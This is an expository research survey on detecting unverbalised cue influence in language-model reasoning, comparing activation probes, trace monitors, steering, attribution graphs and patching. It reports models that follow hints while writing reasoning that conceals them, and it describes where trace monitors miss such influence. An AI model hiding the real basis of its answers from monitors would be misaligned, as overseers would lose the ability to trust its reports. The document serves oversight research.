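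With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the trace and the answer. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that a probe on a deterministic model should therefore be compared with a baseline that tries to reconstruct the same information from the input. For cue influence, the baseline could be a classifier that reads the cued prompt and predicts whether the model will switch its answer. If the classifier did as well as the probe, the activations would add nothing to what can be predicted from the prompt.

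The most likely shortcut for a probe is question difficulty. Models may follow cues more readily on hard questions, and hard questions may produce recognisable activations with or without a cue. *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* raises this possibility about its own result, an AUROC of 0.849 before the trace in a 32-billion-parameter model. It is an informal write-up, and its author calls it rushed and possibly overstated. Probes trained on activations from before the trace scored only about 0.56 on activations from after it, and vice versa, so the early and late probes probably rely on different signals.

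### Comparing the probes with a trace monitor

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes with GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, acting as a trace monitor. It received the cued prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the cue. It judged whether the monitored model would probably have answered differently without the cue, and gave a score from 0 to 1. The comparison covers only motivated and aligned responses, and averages each model's results for each cue over the four question sets.

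Probes using activations from before the trace did about as well as the monitor did with the whole trace. Probes using activations from after the trace did much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat better for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin link Llama's smaller margin to its lower cue recovery, and suggest that Llama may process the cue differently.

They conclude that activations provide a more reliable signal than the trace. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the two detectors had different advantages. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled runs of the same model on the same kind of question with the same cue, while the monitor was given only instructions. The keyword filter had also removed the traces that a monitor could judge most easily. However, the monitor was told exactly which cue to consider, which it would not be in ordinary use. A text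 classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, since it would differ from the probe only in its input.

A stronger monitor can reverse the result. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested detectors on runs in which a "Stanford professor" endorsed an answer, and based the labels on 50 samples with the cue and 50 without it. They scored each detector by multiplying its true-positive rate by its true-negative rate, so random guessing gives 0.25. On questions like those in the training data, GPT-5.2 monitors scored 0.77 and a linear probe scored 0.66. If both rates are equal, these scores correspond to about 88% and 81% accuracy. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the trace scored 0.65, so access to activations gave the linear probe almost no advantage. On questions about everyday physics, which differed from the training data, a probe that pools over the whole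 trace scored highest at 0.67, and the monitor without examples fell to 0.46.

Monitors also differ in the mistakes they make. In the informal write-up, Claude 3 Haiku caught only about a quarter of the influenced runs whose traces did not disclose the cue. Qwen 3.6 Plus caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the runs that the cue had not influenced. The probe caught 88% and wrongly flagged 37%. Comparing the probe with Haiku alone would suggest that the text contains very little evidence of influence, while considering only Qwen's catches would suggest that it contains a lot.

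A probe could also use whether the answer is right as a shortcut, without any evidence about the cue's effect. If a model usually answers correctly without a cue, its aligned responses are usually right and its motivated responses are usually wrong. Suppose it gets 80% of four-option questions right without a cue, always keeps its answer when the cue agrees with it, and is equally likely to follow a cue for any other option. Then 80% of its aligned responses will be right, but only about 7% of its motivated ones. A rule that labels every wrong answer as motivated would have an AUROC of about 0.87.

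A monitor that can answer the questions itself could use this rule without reading the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case that fits, in which an expert always endorsed a wrong option and a monitor correctly classified all 22 selected runs (11 where the answer had changed and 11 controls). According to the paper, the trace was not needed to detect the behaviour.

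A small monitor is less able to use the shortcut because it gets more of the questions wrong. A probe may be able to use it whenever the activations reflect which option the model would have chosen without the cue. Some of the performance gap between Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes and GPT-5-nano could therefore arise because GPT-5-nano is worse at algebra and science. Ivanova and colleagues avoid the problem by having the professor always endorse the correct option, so deferring to the professor and reasoning independently both lead to the correct answer.

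## Checking what a probe has learned

A probe may predict behavioural labels well by detecting difficult questions, low confidence in the answer or a style of writing, rather than the cue's influence. An investigator can look for these shortcuts with simpler classifiers, shuffle the labels to check whether chance explains the result, test the probe on new data, and alter the activations to see whether the answer changes.

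### Baselines that lack the trace or the activations

Problem difficulty is a particular confound in the data that Angdembay and colleagues collected. The positive cases are the 185 Llama and 70 Qwen flips, all on maths problems that the model had first got wrong. The negative cases are 428 Llama and 464 Qwen traces in which the model solved the problem without a suggestion. A probe that could tell hard problems from easy ones would therefore separate the two groups fairly well, even if it detected nothing about the suggestion.

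The main probe is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Its inputs are the activations at the end of the trace, compressed to 50 numbers. Angdembay and colleagues compared it with three classifiers trained on the same labels but with less information. They scored all four by AUROC on traces held out from training.

| Classifier | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
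|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | Activations after the question and trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Question-only probe | Activations after the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features | Simple features of the trace's style | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Text classifier | Text encoded by a separate, small language model | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The question-only probe has no access to the trace, so it cannot detect how the model reached its answer, yet it scores well above chance. The main probe beats the best baseline by about 0.11 AUROC for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. These margins suggest that the activations contain information the baselines missed, though a stronger text classifier might match the probe. The margins don't measure how much of the probe's score comes from the cue, because AUROCs aren't additive.

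The margin also depends on the cue's wording. When the answer-key note replaced the user's suggestion, surface features alone reached 0.704 for Llama, and the probe only 0.731.

The shortcut remains even when every option is cued in turn, as Mirtaheri and Belkin do, although this puts the same questions in both classes. Suppose a model follows every cue on half of the four-option questions and resists every cue on the rest. Each question where it follows the cues gives three motivated responses and one aligned response, while each of the others gives only one aligned response. A classifier that identified the questions on which the model follows cues would separate motivated from aligned responses with an AUROC of 0.75, without any information about which option the cue named.

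### Allowing for the choice of layer

Investigators often train a probe at every layer and report the best one, which may have done well by luck. One of Angdembay and colleagues' comparisons for Llama has 26 traces in one class and 137 in the other. With so few cases, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.06. If Llama's 32 layers gave independent results, the best of 32 uninformative probes would average about 0.63. But neighbouring layers give similar results, so luck inflates the best score by less than this, and no simple formula gives the amount.

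A permutation test estimates it directly. The investigator shuffles the labels among the traces, retrains the probe at every layer, and records the highest AUROC, T. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as high as the real T) / (B + 1).

Each shuffle assigns the same labels at every layer, which preserves the similarity between layers. The main probes on the flips passed, since none of 1,000 shuffles matched the real score for either model.

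Llama's comparison with 26 traces did not pass, with p = 0.19 despite an AUROC of 0.759 at the best layer. Qwen's equivalent comparison had 48 traces in the smaller class, and a lower AUROC of 0.701 gave p = 0.014. Part of the discrepancy arises because the test calculates the score more conservatively, which gave Llama 0.679. The rest is presumably due to the small sample.

Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a trace would mention the cue, and chose the best layer on the same test set they used to report the score. They acknowledge that this makes the scores optimistic. On GPQA, the scores for individual cues ranged from 0.61 to 0.70, with roughly 140 test traces per cue. On a test set of that size, the best of 48 independent, uninformative layers would score about 0.61 on average, so the lowest of these scores may be mostly luck.

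Passing a permutation test rules out only chance. A probe that detects difficult questions would also pass, because difficulty is related to the labels.

### Trying the probe on other data

Angdembay and colleagues next tested their probes on FaithCoT-Bench, a set of traces labelled by people as faithful or unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning. These traces contain no planted cue. The researchers split them by whether the answer was right, because 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers and a detector could otherwise score well by spotting mistakes. Among the wrong answers, the probe has to distinguish faithful traces from unfaithful ones.

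The Llama probe trained on maths flips had an AUROC of 0.616 on this task (p = 0.017), averaged across all layers to avoid having to choose one. The question-only probe, trained on the same flips, scored 0.413, and the text classifier scored 0.476. So neither question difficulty nor the wording of the traces seems to explain the transfer, at least as far as these baselines can measure them.

What the probe did detect is less clear. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both datasets the written reasoning may not have produced the answer that the model would have reached unaided. If so, we might expect the probe to work at least as well on unfaithful traces with correct answers, since all the flips end in correct answers too. But its score there, 0.555, was not significant (p = 0.108). The probe could instead be detecting low confidence in the finished answer. The question-only baseline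 would miss any doubt that arises only after the model has written the trace.

The same maths flips did not produce a working probe for Qwen, which scored 0.484 on the unfaithful errors. With flips from LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Qwen's probe transferred weakly, at 0.553 (p = 0.046), and Llama's did not transfer. The researchers planned only the two maths tests in advance, and Llama's maths result remained significant after they corrected for running two tests (p = 0.034). They did not correct the LogiQA results, which could easily be due to chance. This is evidence of some shared signal in one model, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.616 would be of little practical use.

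### What this means for training data

Angdembay and colleagues created unfaithful traces by giving models the correct answer to a maths problem and instructing them to write convincing reasoning that led to it. For comparison, they had the same models solve problems normally and kept the correct solutions. They deleted the instruction before computing activations, so the probe couldn't detect it directly.

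Probes distinguished the two kinds of trace in all seven models tested, with an AUROC as high as 0.809 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The dataset seems cleaner than the flips because both kinds of trace came from the same problems and ended in correct answers. However, the probes had apparently learned to recognise writing produced on instruction, since Llama's probe scored 0.431 on the human-labelled errors, and neither Llama's nor Qwen's transferred significantly to the human-labelled traces with correct answers.

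Angdembay and colleagues relate this to *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2025). By their account, the paper found that probes perform worse when trained on text from a different distribution or on off-policy text, meaning text the model would not plausibly have written in that context. It also predicted that current deception probes may fail when monitoring a model's natural output.

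Off-policy text is probably not the whole explanation, though. Angdembay and colleagues also deleted the user's suggestion from the flips, so both datasets contain traces written in response to a sentence that the probe's input omits. The difference in task may matter more. A model given a tentative suggestion is still trying to solve the problem, while a model given the instruction is only writing a justification.

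It is therefore safer to train a probe for cue influence on traces from ordinary attempts to answer, with and without a cue. However, if investigators delete the cue before computing activations, they get activations from the model processing the finished trace, which may differ from those present when the model wrote it. They would also have to know which text to delete when using the probe on new runs.

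Angdembay and colleagues recommend testing a probe trained on constructed data against human-labelled traces, and reporting question-only and surface baselines alongside the probe's score. They also recommend checking the data itself to confirm what the labels mean. FaithCoT-Bench's documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers until its maintainers corrected it in July 2026, so anyone who relied on it before then would have analysed the wrong set of traces.

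### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering along the probe's direction is meant to test whether the model uses what the probe detects, which none of these checks shows. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox and colleagues apply this test to their probes for the final yes-or-no answer. Those probes did worst on a logical deduction task, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. On that task the models also benefited most from writing out their reasoning, which fits the idea that they worked out the answer as they wrote.

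If w is the probe's direction and h the activations at its layer, the intervention replaces h with

h + αw

at every token after the prompt. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Cox and colleagues started from questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, with α up to 20 in size.

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so as a control they also steered along random directions of the same length as w and at right angles to it, with a new one for each question. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is guessing will change its answer about half the time, and the random directions often approached that rate at high strengths. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones in all five models and all four tasks. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, Gemma 2 9B and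 Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

Steering also changed the reasoning. In one case, a model that had answered correctly about Lionel Messi wrote after steering that he was a basketball player, and reached the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues argue that a model that invents premises like this is still reasoning coherently towards the new answer, which seems right for this example. In another case, however, a steered model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In a random sample of 200 of the steered traces they had classified, the judge found 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, so much of the steered reasoning was incoherent.

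The intervention also covers the answer tokens, so it may push the model towards writing "yes" at the last moment without changing anything settled before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* comes closer to testing an early belief, because its direction represents how correct each option seems and is located at the end of that option in the prompt. Steering with it led models from three families to invent reasoning for the chosen option. The paper found less of this reasoning on step-by-step maths.

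An early answer can also change later, even if the model would usually give the same answer without the trace. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, more than half of every model's answers changed when they supplied a trace edited to imply the opposite answer.

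None of these prompts contains a planted cue. The results show that a model can have a usable signal of its answer before it starts reasoning, and a cue might work by shifting that signal. To show that a cue works this way, an investigator would need to find the shift between the uncued and cued prompts, then reverse it and recover the uncued answer.

The effect was also almost absent in the one reasoning model tested, GPT-OSS 20B. Its probes were much weaker on three of the tasks. On the anachronism task, the AUROC was still above 0.9, but steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write in the trace. The method may also be poorly suited to this model. Most current models are trained to reason at length, so the results for older instruction-tuned models may not carry over to them.

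### When detection and control come apart

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports another case, besides GPT-OSS 20B, in which a signal could be read but did not give control over the model's behavior. The paper studied medical questions that models answered correctly when resampled but got wrong in extended reasoning. A linear probe detected these failures with 71.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes), but none of 29 steering configurations corrected them. Steering also failed with another model and with science questions from MMLU.

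Angdembay and colleagues' steering test was inconclusive. Steering Llama strongly along the direction for unfaithful errors changed about 11 of 51 answers, compared with 4 for a random direction. Steering equally strongly the opposite way changed about 8, compared with 10 for the random direction. They used only one random direction and describe the causal evidence as weak.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but the model may not ordinarily use that direction. An informal post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, proposes removing the direction as a second test. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, the edit replaces the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the component along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The behaviour should become less common if it depends on that component.

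The post applied this to refusal and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In Llama-3, difference of means and logistic regression each gave a sycophancy probe with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering along either direction changed the behaviour. Removing the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic regression direction had no detectable effect. For refusal in Gemma-2, only the logistic regression direction had a detectable effect when removed.

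According to the post, a difference of means can fail when the two classes also differ in something irrelevant, such as formality. The direction then points partly towards formality, and removing that direction leaves much of the real signal in place. A failed removal is not conclusive, since later layers may rebuild the removed component. Removing the direction would still be a useful test to add for cue probes, where question difficulty and the style of the trace are the obvious candidates for the irrelevant difference.

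### Steering models to mention the cue

Nguyen and colleagues tried to get models to mention the cue in their traces. They took the average activations in traces that mentioned a cue, subtracted the average in traces that did not, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations as it wrote. They tested this on Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B with four cues: a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag, a hint about the grader and an unethical insider tip.

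Only Gemma-3 12B became reliably more likely to mention cues. For the professor's opinion, the results varied greatly between question sets.

| Question set | Probe AUROC for mentions | Change in traces mentioning the cue | Share of cued answers whose trace omits the cue, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | +26 points | 31% → 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.68 | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
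| GPQA | 0.61 | +6 points | 39% → 37% |

Steering barely changed how often the model followed the cue. The share of cued answers went from 32% to 35% on MMLU, and from 71% to 70% on GPQA when averaged over the four cues. If steering had increased mentions by making the model pay more attention to the cue, the model should also have followed the cue noticeably more often. On MMLU, then, steering mostly led the model to mention cue use that it would otherwise have left out, though accuracy also fell by 7 points.

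The GPQA result is less encouraging. Mentions of the professor rose from 55% to 62% of traces, but the share of cued answers that omitted the professor hardly changed. Most of the new mentions must therefore have appeared in traces whose answers did not follow the cue.

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports that steering recovered up to 46% of unfaithful cases in reasoning models, with side effects below 5%. This does not necessarily conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' smaller numbers, because the denominators differ. Occhipinti and colleagues count recoveries only among traces that were initially unfaithful, and they report traces that got worse separately.

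Converted to a similar scale, Nguyen and colleagues' numbers show that steering added a mention of the professor to about 49% of Gemma-3 12B's GPQA traces that lacked one. But it removed the mention from 29% of the traces that had one, so the net gain was only 6 points. On MMLU, steering added a mention to 76% of the traces without one and removed it from only about 5% of those with one. A recovery rate is informative only when losses are low, as Occhipinti and colleagues report.

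In the table above, better probes go with larger steering effects, but this pattern does not hold elsewhere. On MMLU, probes averaged 0.84 for Gemma-3 4B and 0.89 for Qwen-3.5 9B across the four cues, higher than any score in the table, yet steering with the professor cue had almost no effect on either model. Among the GPQA cues for Gemma-3 12B, the grader hint had the highest AUROC (0.66) and the smallest effect (+1 point), while the insider tip had an AUROC of 0.64 and an effect of +18 points. The comparison across models is stronger evidence that probe accuracy does not predict whether steering will work, because those two AUROCs are so close.

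The experiment also tests the probes only indirectly, because Nguyen and colleagues used them to choose a layer and then calculated the steering direction separately. Four ways of calculating it gave similar gains on MMLU, between 24 and 28 points. The researchers compared the directions themselves on GPQA, where some were almost at right angles to others but had comparable effects. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique direction in which the model represents disclosure.

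One of the four methods used templated traces that the model had not written, and it worked about as well as using the model's own traces. Occhipinti and colleagues also found that off-policy data was good enough for steering. These results are compatible with the warnings about off-policy data for probes because the targets differ. A template can show what mentioning a cue looks like, but it can't reproduce what happens inside a model when a cue changes its answer without being mentioned.

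### Models with built-in labels

All these tests are harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain when a model was influenced. One solution is to train a model so that it produces its own labels. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* for the related problem of detecting whether a model has recognised that it is being evaluated.

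Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of evaluation and the sign from the reasoning traces but kept the sign in the answers. Anyone who knows what the sign means can use it to label each response by whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

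The sign depends strongly on whether the prompt describes an evaluation. On MMLU, it appeared in 99.7% of responses, but in 0.1% when the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its rate rose from 5% to 94% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. The rates were stable when the researchers resampled responses, unlike the flips that Angdembay and colleagues found.

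The sign labels positive cases more reliably than negative ones, a weakness it shares with behavioural labels. In 14% of its HarmBench traces, the original model mentioned suspecting that the user was testing it, while the trained model produced the sign in only 5% of responses. On tasks involving tools, the sign remained rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The trained model seems to have learned to mark prompts that look like exam questions, and may recognise other evaluations without marking them.

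Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, all built on the original model so that they could not learn the sign's meaning. The best probe, which read activations just before the reasoning began, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.973. Without that dataset, the probe's median falls to 0.527. It scored 0.794 on real user conversations and close to 0.5 on the two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness.

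One of the other probes took its direction from prompts that explicitly described either an evaluation or ordinary use. As a detector it was at or below chance on every dataset except BIG-Bench Hard but, unexpectedly, its direction was the most effective for steering. Steering one way along it raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Evidently, a direction can change a behaviour even if its usual value doesn't predict when that behaviour occurs.

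These results are a reason for caution when moving probes between models and datasets. They are weaker evidence about probes for planted cues, because a planted cue is a single known sentence, while recognising an evaluation can depend on many features of a prompt. They also don't show that the activations lack the information. A probe trained on the sign itself might find it, but the result would need to be compared with a first-word baseline to be convincing.

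The model in Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not* is a closer match for cue influence. They trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit answer hints while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The model's accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without. By Tian and Pearl's formula, between 61% and 63% of its correct answers with a hint would have been wrong without it, an unusually narrow range. The main remaining uncertainty is which answers those were, and choosing questions the model rarely answers correctly without a hint would reduce it.

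## Tracing the cue's path through the network

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The professor's sentence can reach the answer by several routes. The model may attend to the sentence as it answers, or other tokens may pick up information from the sentence and pass it on. The sentence may also change what the model writes in its trace, which then leads to a different answer. A probe at one layer can detect a signal, but it doesn't show which route the signal took to get there or where it goes next.

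### Turning activations into words

The logit lens translates intermediate activations into words. After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies the same step earlier. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava apply it to z⁽ˡ⁾, the combined output of the attention heads at layer l:

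logits⁽ˡ⁾ = U · LayerNorm(z⁽ˡ⁾),

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the network normally performs before multiplying by U. If "professor" gets one of the highest scores, the heads at that layer have probably retrieved something related to the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava took traces that contained no words from the cue and looked for positions where a cue word was among the five highest-scoring tokens at any layer. Cue words often ranked this high near the word "answer", at contrasting words such as "however", in phrases such as "considering these", and at the start of numbered steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue words' scores peaked twice between layers 20 and 25. Other models had less regular patterns. With the metadata cue, Gemma-3-4B showed none of these patterns on two of its three question sets.

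We would expect some of these hits by chance. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so the top-five lists for a 200-token trace have 200 × 28 × 5 = 28,000 places. If tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 filled those places, a given token would appear about 0.22 times per trace. A list of ten cue tokens, counting capitalised and plural forms separately, would produce about two hits. Real top-five lists are far from random, so this is only a rough guide. A better baseline would be the number of hits in uncued runs on the same questions, or the number of hits for an authority the prompt did not mention, such as "Harvard", in cued runs, but Zaman and Srivastava report neither.

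The positions of the hits also need a baseline, because words like "answer" and "however" are common in reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava examined a window of nine tokens around each hit. If one token in twenty matched one of their patterns, 37% of randomly placed windows (1 − 0.95⁹) would contain at least one such token.

As with probes, even a rate far above chance would not show that the cue affects the answer. The positions fit Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that probes recover the cued option best at the start and end of the trace. Zaman and Srivastava say the logit lens gives a coarse view, and they use mediation analysis to test for causal effects.

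### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An attribution graph estimates how much each internal signal contributes to the next one. To build it, researchers replace the MLPs with a more readable substitute called a transcoder, which breaks their activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name a feature after the text that activates it or the output it promotes. The graph for one prompt links its tokens to the active features, and those features to the possible next tokens. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the weight of a link from feature s to target t as

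A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the feature's activation and w(s→t) is its effective linear influence on the target. A feature with an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 therefore adds 1.5 to its target.

Researchers used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, responded to a suggested answer. The problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8, which makes the product 4. The true value is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it came from the user's suggestion.

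The graph for the token "8" in "0.8" contained the following steps:

1. The user's suggestion activated features for "4".
2. The 5 in the prompt, together with the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5", activated features for "5" and for dividing by 5.
3. These features activated one that represents 4/5 = 0.8.
4. That feature activated others that promote "8" as the next token.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing groups of features and letting the network continue. Suppressing any group reduced the activity of the groups after it. Suppressing the features for 4/5 or for "8" made the model less likely to write 8, and suppressing those for "4", "5" or division by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8. The researchers then changed the number that the user suggested, and the trace consistently ended at the new number. This test needs no access to activations and is the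 best evidence that the suggestion determined the answer, while the graph adds an explanation of how it did so.

The comparison covers only three prompts and some variations of them. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, the model took the square root of 64 and reached the same result whatever the user suggested. In the third prompt, which contained no suggestion, the model claimed to use a calculator it did not have and apparently guessed the cosine. The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, which an investigator looking for an unknown cue would not have.

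The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graphs also do not show why the model attended to the user's suggestion. This is a serious gap when studying cues, because information can move from the cue's tokens to other tokens only through attention.

### A detector built from attribution graphs

Tracing full graphs for long traces takes a lot of compute, so Shen and colleagues' detector, CIE-Scorer, traces only a few tokens in each sentence. It picks tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence and the predictions that follow. A neural network then compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. For comparison, the detector also averages the ordinary layer-15 activations over each sentence.

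These steps give two descriptions of the trace, each with one vector per sentence. CIE-Scorer links the sentences within each description by order and similarity, then computes a distance between the two descriptions using both the vectors and the links. Training lowers the distance for traces that people labelled faithful and raises it for those they labelled unfaithful. CIE-Scorer classifies a new trace as unfaithful if its distance exceeds a threshold.

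On traces from Llama-3.1-8B in FaithCoT-Bench, CIE-Scorer was 69% to 78% accurate across four question sets. A language model that judged the same traces with a detailed rubric was 53% to 74% accurate. CIE-Scorer also used about half as much memory as an earlier graph-based detector, which failed on two of the four sets because tracing every token was too demanding.

A large distance does not necessarily mean the trace misdescribes the model's computation. Both descriptions come from activations, and training determines which differences between them matter, so the detector could be responding to anything that distinguishes the two classes, such as the wrong answers that are common among this benchmark's unfaithful traces. None of the paper's eleven baselines is a classifier trained on the question alone or on the text of the trace, so the results do not show how much the graphs contribute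 beyond these shortcuts. The labels also cover unfaithful reasoning in general, and it is unknown whether CIE-Scorer would detect a planted cue.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Another approach is to remove pieces of text and measure how the probability of the later text changes. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a method called AttriCoT, which needs token probabilities but not activations. It divides the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences, and fits the equation

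log P(yₜ) ≈ α₁I(x₁) + α₂I(x₂) + … + β₁I(y₁) + β₂I(y₂) + … + γ

for each unit yₜ that the model wrote. The x's are the units of the prompt, the y's on the right are the earlier units of the trace, and I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The left side is an average over the tokens in the unit. A large α or β means that the unit made yₜ more likely.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient equals the drop in log-probability from removing that unit. Suppose the model gives answer B a probability of 0.9 after the full prompt and trace, and 0.6 without the professor's sentence. The coefficient linking that sentence to the answer is then ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41.

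The professor's sentence would also get a coefficient for every sentence in the trace. If the largest is for a sentence arguing that B fits the evidence, the cue probably encouraged that argument. If the only large one is for the answer, the cue probably acted mainly at the end. A prompt of 10 units and a trace of 40 would take about 50 passes through the network, without generating any new text. Wei and colleagues tested the method on ordinary maths, science and logic questions, so its performance on planted cues is still unproven. On the maths questions in GSM8K, its scores predicted the model's behaviour up to 15–30% better than those of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks a sentence and measures the change in the probabilities of later tokens.

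Redundant text can mislead the method. If the prompt mentions the professor's opinion twice, removing either mention may change very little, so both get low scores. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of units, but their equation adds up separate contributions and has no term for two sentences that can substitute for each other.

The cue's coefficient for the answer can also be small even when the cue was decisive. Once the trace contains a persuasive argument for B, the model may choose B with or without the professor's sentence. The cue's influence then appears in the coefficients that link the cue to the argument and the argument to the answer. These coefficients measure how likely the model was to write that exact argument. An investigator has to resample the trace to find out what the model would have written instead.

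### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

Deleting a sentence affects everything after it, whereas blocking attention can stop some later tokens from attending to the sentence but not others. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the investigator sets a token's score to −∞, its weight becomes zero and the head takes no information from it.

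*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to make answers depend more on the trace. The model writes its trace normally, but its answer tokens are blocked from attending to the question. They can still attend to the trace and the answer options. To test the effect, Wang and colleagues kept the trace fixed and replaced the question with a different one. In Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this changed 35.8% of answers without the block and 1.8% with it. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the share fell from 32.4% to 2.8%. With the block, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4% on ARC-Easy and fell from 86.2% to 84.4% on ARC-Challenge, so attending to the question was rarely necessary once the trace was finished.

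They also replaced the trace with dots, which changed 4.2% of ARC-Easy answers without the block and 61.0% with it. That increase is less informative, because a model with access to neither the question nor the trace has little information to base an answer on, so its answers are bound to change.

Blocking attention from the answer to the question removes only the direct route. The trace's tokens attended to the question while the model was writing them, so their activations may contain information about it that the words do not express. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, describes the same leak through tokens between the question and the answer. It interprets the effect of a block as what direct reading adds to the information that reaches the answer indirectly. Wang and colleagues count information in the trace's activations as part of the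 trace's contribution. For monitoring, treating this route as visible reasoning would be misleading, because a trace monitor sees only the words.

No published study appears to have blocked attention to a cue's own tokens while leaving the rest of the question visible. The experiment would be simple on an open-weight model. Blocking every later token from reading the professor's sentence would be almost the same as deleting it, because the sentence would have no other way to affect them. Partial blocks would be more informative:

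| Tokens that cannot attend to the cue | What a return to the uncued answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| The rest of the prompt | Other prompt tokens pass on information about the cue |
| The trace, which the model writes again | The model reads the cue directly while reasoning |
| The answer | The model reads the cue directly when answering |

If blocking did not restore the uncued answer, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cue's influence might have switched to another route. The experiment would also need a control that blocks a neutral sentence of the same length. Placing the cue at the end of the prompt would help, because fewer prompt tokens could pass on its influence. Zaman and Srivastava put their cue before the question, where every token of the question can attend to it.

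### Patching in activations from an uncued run

Activation patching replaces a chosen activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation is enough to cause at least part of the difference between the two outputs. To trace a cue, the researcher copies activations from the uncued run into the cued one and checks whether the original answer returns.

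Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patched individual attention heads. They used four types of cue, all pointing to wrong options: the user's opinion, an invented earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and an example that gave the same question the wrong label. They looked for flips, where a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced each head's output with its output from the uncued prompt and counted how many flips this reversed. They then patched the eight most effective heads together on other flips.

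In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, these eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the flips, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. About a fifth of Llama's test flips were also used to select its heads, so its result may be slightly inflated. When Gupta and colleagues left one cue type out of the selection in two models, the selected heads still reversed between 60% and 98% of the flips from that cue type, so the different cues seem to share much of their path. But in Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

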